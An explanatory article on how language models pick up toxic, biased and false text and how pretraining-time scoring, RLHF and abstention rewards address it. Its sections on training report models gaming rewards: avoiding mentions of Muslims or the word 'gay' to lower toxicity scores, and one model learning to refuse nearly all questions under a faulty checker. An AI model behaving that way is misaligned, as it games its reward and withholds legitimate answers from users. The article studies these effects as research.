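# Training language models against offensive, biased and false text: reinforcement-learning penalties and pretraining on human preferences

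## How language models learn offensive, biased and false text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train a neural network to predict each word from the words before it, using a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. The trained model can then write by making one such prediction after another. Internet text includes insults, prejudices and common misconceptions, and a model that predicts this text well can also produce similar text. Researchers have used automatic scores of how undesirable a text is to address this problem in two ways. One is to let a trained model write and penalise the bad samples through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward. The other is to use the scores during the original training, so that good and bad passages affect the model differently from the beginning.

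### A probability for every text

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. A model π gives every possible sequence of tokens x a probability π(x). There are far too many sequences to list these probabilities, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of a hundred tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Instead, the model computes a probability at each position for every token that could come next, and π(x) is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens in x.

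π(x) = π(x₁) × π(x₂ | x₁) × π(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the first set of probabilities, adds it to the text, computes the probabilities for the next position, and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same prompt (the text a user supplies as a start) can lead to a harmless answer one time and an offensive one another. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing an insult will eventually produce one if enough people use it, and training can greatly reduce that chance without bringing it to zero.

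### Pretraining as imitation

Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the largest. It adjusts the model's parameters θ, the billions of numbers inside the network, so as to make the training text as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. The quantity to maximise is

L(θ) = Σ log πθ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every position t in every document of the corpus. In words, the model earns more the higher the probability it gave to the token that really came next.

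This formula does not measure whether a passage is civil or correct. Suppose that in the corpus, "If you smash a mirror, you will have" continues with "seven years of bad luck" eight times in ten, and replies to some type of forum post open with an insult one time in twenty. The formula reaches its maximum when the model gives the superstition a probability of 0.8 and the insult a probability of 0.05. A model that lowers either probability, and so produces more accurate or more polite text, scores worse.

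*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Lin and colleagues asked several sizes of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has high likelihood on the training text. They distinguish it from an ordinary failure of learning, such as GPT-3 giving 14,812 for 1241 × 123, when the product is 152,643. Better learning should reduce arithmetic errors but make imitative falsehoods more common, since a better imitator reproduces misconceptions more faithfully. In their tests, the largest models were generally the least truthful. Some of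 that trend may be an artefact, because they had thrown out many draft questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right.

Models also produce falsehoods that nobody wrote. The training objective rewards plausible continuations, and a made-up date or citation can be plausible. Aboulalaâ cites a theorem of Kalai and Vempala about models whose stated probabilities match real frequencies. Such a model invents facts at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its corpus, and cleaner data does not remove this minimum.

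Social bias can come from the way a corpus is assembled as well as from prejudice in individual documents, according to Korbak's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*. Some people write far more online than others, moderators delete some kinds of post, and the programs that collect web pages reach only some sites. As a result, certain viewpoints are more common in the corpus than among the public. Even a perfect imitation of the corpus would therefore misrepresent the people it came from.

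The

 share of a modern corpus that counts as objectionable depends on who is scoring it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic safety classifier over a 500-billion-token sample of recent training text. Documents rated 3 or higher, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), made up 5.5% of the tokens, or over 27 billion, though "harmful" here covers more than rudeness. Maximum-likelihood training gives each of those tokens the same weight as a token from an encyclopedia.

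Pretraining produces the base model, π0, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling law, much as a scraped web page might. By the same logic, if a prompt looks like the start of a quarrel, the model is likely to continue the quarrel.

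### Entropy, perplexity and KL divergence

Three quantities describe what training does to a distribution. Entropy measures how spread out it is:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x).

With natural logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33, and a coin with two heads has zero. A model with very low entropy writes nearly the same thing every time.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each actual token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model that gave one token a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.02 has a perplexity of 10 over the pair, the same as a model that gave each of them 0.1. Low perplexity on internet text indicates that a model imitates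 that text well, including its insults. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) lists perplexity, entropy and the frequency of repetitions as ways to detect a loss of fluency and diversity in a model after further training.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

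The KL divergence between P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping P and Q can change its value. Each term in the sum is weighted by the first distribution's probability, so a disagreement counts heavily only where that distribution assigns substantial probability.

An example with only two kinds of text, civil and offensive, shows this. Each row below compares a model with the target it should match. In the first row, the target contains a fair amount of offensive text and the model almost none. In the second row, the two are swapped.

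| Target (civil / offensive) | Model (civil / offensive) | KL(target ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 99.9% / 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 99.9% / 0.1% | 90% / 10% | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The first entry, for instance, is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.001), which is about −0.09 + 0.46 = 0.37. As the 0.1% approaches zero, both entries of 0.37 grow without limit, while both entries of 0.10 rise only to about 0.105.

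The forward divergence, which puts the target first, penalizes a model for missing some of the target's mass, so a model fitted this way tends to spread over everything the target contains. The reverse divergence, which puts the model first, penalizes a model for putting mass where the target has none. It penalizes omissions fairly lightly, so the fitted model may cover only part of the target.

Pretraining works in the forward direction. Take the corpus as the target, and the divergence becomes

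KL(corpus ‖ πθ) = −H(corpus) − average of log πθ(x) over the corpus.

The entropy of the corpus does not depend on the model, so minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising the likelihood. A model that gave zero probability to the insults in its corpus would incur an infinite loss. Pretraining on raw internet text therefore penalises the model for leaving offensive text out. The model is penalised only indirectly for giving probability to text that the corpus lacks, because that probability is not available for other text. According to Aboulalaâ, this weaker penalty is the reason models can write new sentences at all, and part of the reason they write plausible false ones.

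### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning means training the base model further, on much less data and for a narrower purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, people collect examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them by maximum likelihood, as before. Korbak cites work in which about a thousand prompts and responses brought gains comparable, in human evaluation, to those of more elaborate methods. But someone has to find or write the good examples, and they show the model only what to write, not what to avoid.

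In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. The rule by which it picks an action is its policy. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat, whose policy is the rule for switching the heater on or off at each temperature. When the agent is a language model, the model itself is the policy, and an action is usually a complete continuation of a prompt.

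Training then repeats a cycle of sampling, scoring and reinforcing. For example, the model might write four continuations, or rollouts, of one prompt. A toxicity classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be offensive, scores each rollout, and the reward is the negative of that score. Suppose the four rewards are −0.02, −0.05, −0.90 and −0.03, which average −0.25. The update lowers the probability of the third rollout, whose reward is well below the average, and raises the probability of the other three. The updated model then generates new rollouts for the next cycle.

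During pretraining, the context at every step is a passage from the corpus, never the model's own writing. Reinforcement learning trains the model almost entirely on text it wrote itself, so the penalty applies to what the model tends to write. This is an advantage, but an offensive continuation too rare to appear among the rollouts receives no penalty.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known version, and most providers of language models depend heavily on it, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). The outline has three steps:

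1. People look at pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score r such that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. The predicted probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so a lead of two points corresponds to 88%.
3. The language model goes through the cycle of sampling, scoring and reinforcing with the reward model as judge, usually with an added penalty for KL divergence from the model as it stood before this step.

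The scores are uncertain because the human judgements behind them are uncertain. Korbak and colleagues note that in two of the best-known projects, annotators agreed with one another on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. To score offensiveness alone, a developer can skip the first two steps and use a ready-made classifier, but that classifier was also trained on similar human judgements.

### Correcting the model or changing how it learns

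Developers can use a score for bad text to change how a model learns from the start, but they usually use it to correct the finished model. Minder and colleagues and *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) both describe safety training as still mainly a part of post-training, which is everything that follows pretraining. Correction is practical because, if the scores turn out to be faulty, repeating a short round of fine-tuning takes little compute, whereas repeating pretraining means going through the whole corpus again.

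One argument against correcting a model after pretraining is that the model has by then spent nearly all of its training learning to reproduce the corpus, including the objectionable parts. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that large models are quite resistant to forgetting what they have learned. They also argue that deleting every bad document beforehand leaves the model with less text and less varied text to learn from. They instead propose pretraining with human feedback, in which an automatic score changes how the model learns from each passage.

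Researchers did a good deal of new work on the pretraining stage in 2025 and 2026. Some groups remove harmful documents or have another model rewrite them. Li and colleagues keep the text and insert "Safe" or "Unsafe" after every passage of up to about a hundred words. Minder and colleagues add first-person comments to a tenth of the documents, in the voice of a character with the values they want the model to have. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes mixing synthetic documents into the ordinary training data and presents this as a complement to post-training.

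## Scoring text for offensiveness and social bias

A developer who wants to penalise a model's bad samples, or to treat the bad passages of a corpus differently, needs to score how bad each text is. Corpora run to billions of sentences, so people judge a small set of texts and a program learns to predict their judgements on the rest. Scores for offensive language usually measure toxicity. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Because this definition depends on how a reader is likely to react, it fits insults and threats better than a calmly worded argument that some group is inferior. It does not depend on whether a text is true.

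### From human labels to a reward

Korbak and colleagues scored toxicity with Detoxify, a free set of classifiers that Laura Hanu and the company Unitary released in 2020. The version they used was trained on nearly two million online comments published by Borkan and colleagues, 450,000 of which also have labels for the identities they mention. According to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, up to ten annotators rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or hard to say.

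The classifier, a small neural network, outputs a probability p that a comment is toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, describe how they trained a similar classifier on comments from the same source. They set the target y to the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, and minimised the cross-entropy

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

This quantity is smallest when p equals y. If three in ten annotators call a comment toxic, the classifier's best output is 0.3, so its output predicts the share of readers who would object.

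Korbak and colleagues use the negative of this probability as the reward, so the best possible reward is zero. A text can come close to that just by being dull, because the score doesn't measure relevance or interest.

The score measures the classifier's confidence that a text is offensive, not the severity of the offence. Welbl and colleagues warn against confusing the two when using Perspective API, a widely used scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. A score of 0.7 indicates higher confidence than 0.5, but the text may be no more offensive. A reward based on such a score can penalise mild but unmistakable rudeness more heavily than a veiled threat that half of readers would miss. Human raters also often disagree about toxicity. When Welbl and colleagues had people rate model outputs, agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

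### Sentences, documents and thresholds

Detoxify was trained on comments, which are mostly short, while a web document can run to thousands of words. Korbak and colleagues therefore split their training documents into sentences and scored each one separately. Sentence scores also show where the offensive material is. Suppose a document has 40 sentences, of which one scores 0.95 and the others 0.001. The average is about 0.025, so a rule based only on the average would probably treat the whole document as harmless. With sentence scores, the one offensive sentence can be singled out during training while the model learns normally from the other 39.

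A sentence scored alone loses its context. If a news report quotes a threat and then describes the conviction of the man who made it, the scorer rates the threat without the conviction. As a compromise, Li and colleagues used passages of up to about a hundred words, which keep some context and still locate the problem fairly well.

A developer must also decide whether to use the score as it is or to cut it at a threshold. A continuous score preserves the difference between 0.02 and 0.9, but it also brings every small classifier error into training. A threshold of 0.5 removes small errors that don't cross it, but treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike. Korbak and colleagues used a far lower threshold in one of their methods, counting a sentence as good only if its toxicity probability was below about 0.0006. At that setting, "bad" includes many sentences that no reader would find offensive, and the method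 depends on the classifier ranking sentences sensibly at the very bottom of its scale.

### Guard models and language-model judges

Guard models, a newer kind of scorer than Detoxify, are language models fine-tuned to classify whether a text is safe. Li and colleagues labelled their pretraining passages with Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters that also assigns each unsafe passage a category, such as violence. Guard models usually apply a broad safety policy written for requests to chatbots, so "unsafe" and "toxic" only partly overlap. For example, politely worded instructions for a burglary can be unsafe without being toxic.

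A third option is to give a general-purpose language model written instructions and ask it to judge the text. Such a judge can take context into account, and a developer can change the criterion by rewriting the instructions instead of collecting new labels, but it takes far more compute per text. Li and colleagues used the small guard model to label a corpus of 100 billion tokens and a larger general model, GPT-5.4-mini, to judge the finished models' answers in safety tests. Judges can also supply the reward during pretraining.

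### Scoring a model with RealToxicityPrompts

Researchers use the same scores to measure how toxic a finished model is. The best-known test comes from Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from English web text, with equal numbers from four bands of Perspective score, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores them all. The test then reports two figures:

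- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

GPT-3 had a toxicity probability of 0.87 on toxic prompts and 0.50 on non-toxic ones. This measure is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic, so it can be high even when few continuations are toxic. If each continuation has a 2.7% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability is about 0.50.

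Gehman and colleagues also checked Perspective against their own judgement. They agreed with it on 88% of a sample of web documents but only 80% of a sample of text written by GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. So the classifier is less reliable on model output, which is the text it has to score during reinforcement learning.

Perspective API's last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what the closure means for a field that has relied on Perspective for measurement. After that date, nobody will be able to score new models with Perspective to compare them with older results. Detoxify and other open classifiers can be downloaded and kept, but their scores are not interchangeable with Perspective's.

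### Errors on identity terms and dialect

Toxicity classifiers make systematic mistakes on text that mentions certain groups of people. Borkan and colleagues explain that a classifier learns the simplest associations that predict its labels. Abusive comments often name the groups they attack, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" raise the score even in harmless sentences. Unitary also warns in its model card that Detoxify is likely to flag swearing whatever the tone or intent.

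Borkan and colleagues measure the problem by comparing harmless comments that mention a group with toxic comments that do not. If the classifier often gives the harmless comments higher scores, no single threshold can classify both sets correctly. A smaller upward shift can still affect training, even if the harmless comments continue to score below the toxic ones. Suppose harmless sentences score 0.02 on average, but 0.30 when they mention Muslims. A model trained to avoid high scores can raise its reward by no longer mentioning Muslims.

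Dialect has a similar effect. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, an older classifier in the Detoxify family, on African American English and standard American English. The African American English received an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high and an "identity hate" score 8.8 times as high. Annotators are part of the cause. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) cite a 2019 experiment by Maarten Sap and others in which annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its author's likely dialect.

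Newer scorers are better in English, though far from reliable. Sabadin and colleagues ran five open systems on HateCheck, a public set of test sentences. They used 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult in order to object to it, and about 140 hateful ones that contain no slur or swear word. The last column of the table gives the chance that a system ranks a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. (For the keyword list, which gives no score, it is the average of the accuracies on the two sets.)

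| System (English) | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

Individual human annotators averaged 0.99 accuracy on the same English sentences. The harmless sentences are deliberately difficult look-alikes of hateful ones, so these results don't mean that a classifier would flag half of ordinary text. The guard models were also used outside their intended task, and the toxicity classifier was a multilingual model, not Detoxify. But the small Qwen3Guard, which Li and colleagues used on their corpus, flagged four in ten of the harmless sentences. Even the 8-billion-parameter version missed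 63% of the hateful sentences in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters.

*Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of the safety filters in image generators, found that two text filters made opposite errors on African American English. One over-flagged harmless prompts in the dialect, while OpenAI's moderation service was more likely to miss harmful prompts when they were written in it.

### What detoxification did to minority language in 2021

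Two studies from 2021 showed that a language model trained or steered with a biased classifier's scores becomes worse at the language of the people whose text the classifier scores wrongly.

Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, and then retrained it from scratch on versions of C4 without the documents that had high Perspective scores. The strictest filter kept only the 22% of documents that scored 0.05 or lower. They also tried filtering the model's outputs and using a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it generated text. All three methods sharply reduced automatically measured toxicity. On non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity probability fell from 0.44 to 0.17 with the strictest training filter, and to 0.01 when they also filtered the outputs.

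Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen, but their ratings also showed that the Perspective score had become much less informative. When Perspective still scored a strongly detoxified model's output above 0.75, the raters usually judged it non-toxic. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Further training against such a score would mainly teach the model to avoid that word.

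Welbl and colleagues also found that the filtered models predicted text less well, as measured by loss (the logarithm of perplexity). The strictest filter raised the loss by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. Filtering also affected some harmless texts more than others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it predicted the sentences about women less well. Among the ethnic groups tested, loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Tweets in African American English started with a higher loss than tweets typical of white Americans (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

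Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, left pretraining alone and applied four methods to a finished GPT-2 model:

- fine-tuning on non-toxic comments;
- steering the model's internal activations with a toxicity classifier;
- combining its predictions with those of a second, smaller model trained for the purpose;
- generating ten texts and keeping the least toxic.

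They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. With the second method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in mainstream English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. The third method's strength is adjustable. At zero strength, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on mainstream English. With strong detoxification, the ratio was almost 400. Crowdworkers who compared continuations also found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African American English.

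Xu and colleagues attribute some of the general rise in perplexity to a mismatch between their training data, which were comments, and their test data, which were tweets. This mismatch alone does not explain why harmless minority text fared worse than harmless mainstream text. They trace that difference to the labels, because annotators unfamiliar with African American English misjudge it as toxic and toxic comments often target minorities. If they are right, any method that learns from such labels inherits the problem. Neither study used reinforcement learning, and both tested models that are tiny by current standards, so their results are weak evidence of the size of the effect today.

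### Dialect in reward models

More recent work finds a similar preference in the reward models used for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts. Each prompt came with a better and a worse response, and a model was counted as correct if it scored the better one higher. They then converted all the texts into African American English, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked, and repeated the test. All 17 models became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

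This can affect safety. In one example, a reward model preferred the response that refused when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred the response that gave the number when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models also gave the converted responses lower scores than the originals, usually by a wide margin. Even when the prompt was in African American English, they gave higher scores to responses in mainstream English. Training a chatbot with these rewards would push it towards mainstream English, whichever dialect its users write in.

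The conversion rules may account for some of this, since readers rated one part of the conversion only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets and their mainstream equivalents. Nine models preferred the African American version and six the mainstream one, several of them only slightly. This test is not conclusive either, because tweets without a prompt are unlike the text reward models are trained on. The loss of accuracy is better supported than the general tendency to score the dialect lower, which may depend on the kind of text.

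The same problem can arise before a reward model is used. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that the automatic filters used to clean pretraining corpora remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. Welbl and colleagues had produced this effect on purpose, but here it occurs in ordinary data preparation.

### Bias as a property of many outputs

A better classifier would reduce these errors but still miss some kinds of bias. The sentence "The nurse said she would be back in an hour" is fine on its own, but if a model writes "she" in 90% of its sentences about nurses whose sex is unknown, it is repeating a stereotype. A toxicity score cannot detect this bias because it appears only in the rate across many sentences. Welbl and colleagues explicitly left aside biases that "only manifest statistically over many samples".

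Suppose a developer wants p, the share of sentences with "she" rather than "he", to be 50%. A toxicity classifier gives both kinds of sentence practically the same reward, so the reward does not push p toward 50%. The developer might therefore add a penalty c to every sentence with "she". The average penalty is then c × p, which is lowest when p is zero, so the model would end up writing "he" every time, a worse skew than the original.

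KL-regularised reinforcement learning, which also penalises the model for moving away from the base model, prevents this extreme result. The best policy then multiplies the odds of "she" by exp(−c/β), where β is the weight on the KL divergence. Odds of 90 to 10 are 9, so a penalty of c = β × log 9, or about 2.2β, reduces them to 1, which is a share of exactly 50%. The same penalty divides the odds by nine for every occupation, so it gives an even split only for those that start at 90% "she". An occupation that started at 60% would fall to 14%, and one that started at 99% would still be at 92%.

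A penalty that works for all of them has to depend on the rate itself. For example, a developer could generate a batch of continuations for each occupation, measure the share p of "she", and penalise its squared distance from one half, (p − 0.5)². The slope of this penalty is 2(p − 0.5). At 90% the slope is 0.8, so another "she" raises the penalty. At 50% the slope is zero, and at 40% it is −0.2, so another "she" lowers the penalty. The reward for a sentence therefore depends on what else the model has written, and a classifier that reads one text at a time cannot compute it. Some training methods avoid the per-text reward and constrain the whole distribution to match the desired rate.

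Measuring rates also requires many samples. With 20 continuations from a balanced model, chance alone typically moves the observed share of "she" about 11 points away from 50%. Reducing that error to 3 points takes nearly 280 continuations for each occupation in each round of measurement.

Someone also has to choose the target rate, because no classifier can determine whether it should be 50%, the actual share of women among nurses, or something else. A model's text can meet the target overall and still be stereotyped. For example, a model could reach 50% by writing "she" for every junior nurse and "he" for every senior one.

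Standard measures of quality can miss this kind of skew too. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters that discard some of a model's outputs. If the filter has at least a probability ε of keeping any given text, the filtered model gives each text at least ε times its original probability, so the loss on a text of n tokens rises by at most −(log ε)/n per token. A filter that discarded 99 of every 100 texts about actresses would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.046 per token, which is easy to overlook. So although a large gap in loss between groups is good evidence of bias, a small gap is only weak evidence that the model is fair.

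### Overt and covert bias

Overt bias is what a model expresses about a group that is named, while covert bias is treating people differently based only on a hint of their group, such as a dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes experiments by Valentin Hofmann and others in which language models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it.

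Preference training is better suited to reducing overt bias. Annotators can mark down an insulting generalisation about a named group, but when they read a lukewarm assessment of a job applicant, they cannot see that the same applicant would have received a warmer one for writing in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues, citing Hofmann's work, warn that alignment methods may suppress the overt signs of racial biases from pretraining while the biases persist covertly.

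Some evidence also favours safety training. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version lacking its safeguards, using questions in African American English. Without the safeguards, accuracy fell by only 1%, but the explanations became simpler, with readability scores 11% higher. Since the models already gave simpler explanations to speakers of the dialect, the safeguards seem to have limited this simplification. The comparison covers a single pair of models, and readability is very different from the negative judgements of people that Hofmann's group measured. Still, the result suggests that safety training can sometimes reduce differences in treatment that no annotator was asked to look for.

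## Scoring text for falsehood

A program can usually recognize an insult from the words alone, but to score text for falsehood it needs information from outside the text. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" have the same tone and grammar, and a toxicity classifier gives both a score near zero. To tell them apart, a program can use a reference answer that somebody has already checked, documents that it retrieves, or whatever the scoring model learned in its own training.

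The scoring model's own knowledge is the easiest of these to use and the least reliable. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that even the best language models struggle to judge the facts in a long answer, because they are themselves prone to hallucination (making plausible but false statements). A scoring model that learned from the same web text as the model it scores may also share that model's misconceptions.

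The scorer also needs a definition of truth. For TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues counted a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false. They called an answer truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replies "No comment" to every question is therefore perfectly truthful, so they also rated whether answers were informative. The best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A human participant scored 94% and 87%. Any reward for truthfulness must take informativeness into account too, because a model can most easily avoid false claims by saying nothing.

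### Reference answers, single claims and whole responses

Comparison with a reference answer works best for questions that have one short answer. Even then, a text-matching rule can mark "JFK" wrong because the reference is "John F. Kennedy". In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a model with the same reward, using a rule-based checker for one and a language model that compared each answer with the reference for the other. The version trained with the rule-based checker learned to refuse nearly everything. It answered 3.6% of the test questions wrongly and almost none correctly, while the version trained with the language-model checker got 56.6% right. The rules probably marked so many correct answers wrong that refusing earned more reward than answering.

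A biography or an explanation has no single reference answer, so one approach is to split the text into separate claims, search for evidence on each, and have a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. The score is factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore, a program of this kind that looks for evidence with Google Search. It originally took about two minutes per response, far too slow for reinforcement learning, but they cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies a similar check to each sentence of the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and treats fillers such as "Wait" as neutral.

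The other solution is to judge the response as a whole. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, retrieve documents and ask a language model whether anything in the response contradicts them. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. (A judge can also use three levels, as in one method that works during pretraining.)

Under these designs, a biography that makes 20 claims and gets one wrong has a precision of 0.95 but a whole-response reward of 0. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, a response with 20 claims passes the whole-response test 36% of the time and one with five claims passes 77% of the time, so the test favours short answers. The designs also differ on claims that nobody can check. An invented birthday that no web page mentions lowers the precision because it lacks support, but it passes the whole-response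 test because no document contradicts it.

### False statements and unfounded ones

A statement can be true even though the model had no grounds for making it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Even a correct date would have been a guess. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, a lucky guess is rewarded as much as knowledge. This matters less over many questions, because a random guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times in 365, which lowers the average reward for guessing.

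Common misconceptions, such as the superstition about broken mirrors, are false but have plenty of support in the training corpus. Kalai and colleagues define hallucination as plausible falsehood, but note that some researchers define it as output without grounding in the training data. A model that repeats the superstition is hallucinating under the first definition but not the second.

Teaching a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure helps with the birthday question, but does little for the mirror question if the model is confident of the superstition. In that case, training has to reward answers that contradict the corpus, which requires a scorer that has the right answer.

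### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after pretraining because developers grade them like students in an exam that gives no marks for blank answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −c, and an abstention 0. If the model's best answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

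q − c(1 − q),

which is positive only when q is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, answering pays above a confidence of 0.5. With c = 3 the threshold is 0.75, and with c = 9 it is 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 beside the 0.75 threshold, but their own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer when c = 1, for an expected reward of 0.2, and abstain when c = 3, where answering would earn −0.6 on average. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining.

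*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Kalai and colleagues' main proposal is to state the threshold in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks, so that a model can adjust to it.

### Training models to abstain

Wei and colleagues tested this kind of reward on Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been post-trained. They trained it on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and let it read retrieved documents before answering. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Wrong answers, all of which they count as hallucinations, fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. Correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and abstentions from about 8% to 24%.

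They also varied the reward for abstaining. If the reward is +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and *a* for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward when *q*, the probability that the answer is correct, exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. The table lists this threshold beside their results.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
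| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The results change in the direction the formula predicts. Treating abstention as an error practically eliminated it. From the top row to the third, abstentions mostly replaced wrong answers, which fell by 20 points while correct answers fell by under 4. From the third row to the bottom, wrong answers fell by another 3.6 points, but correct answers fell by 6.1. Wei and colleagues kept the neutral reward.

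Without retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, and correct answers fell from 40.1% to 38.7%. So in that setting the model mostly learned which questions not to answer, rather than how to answer more of them correctly.

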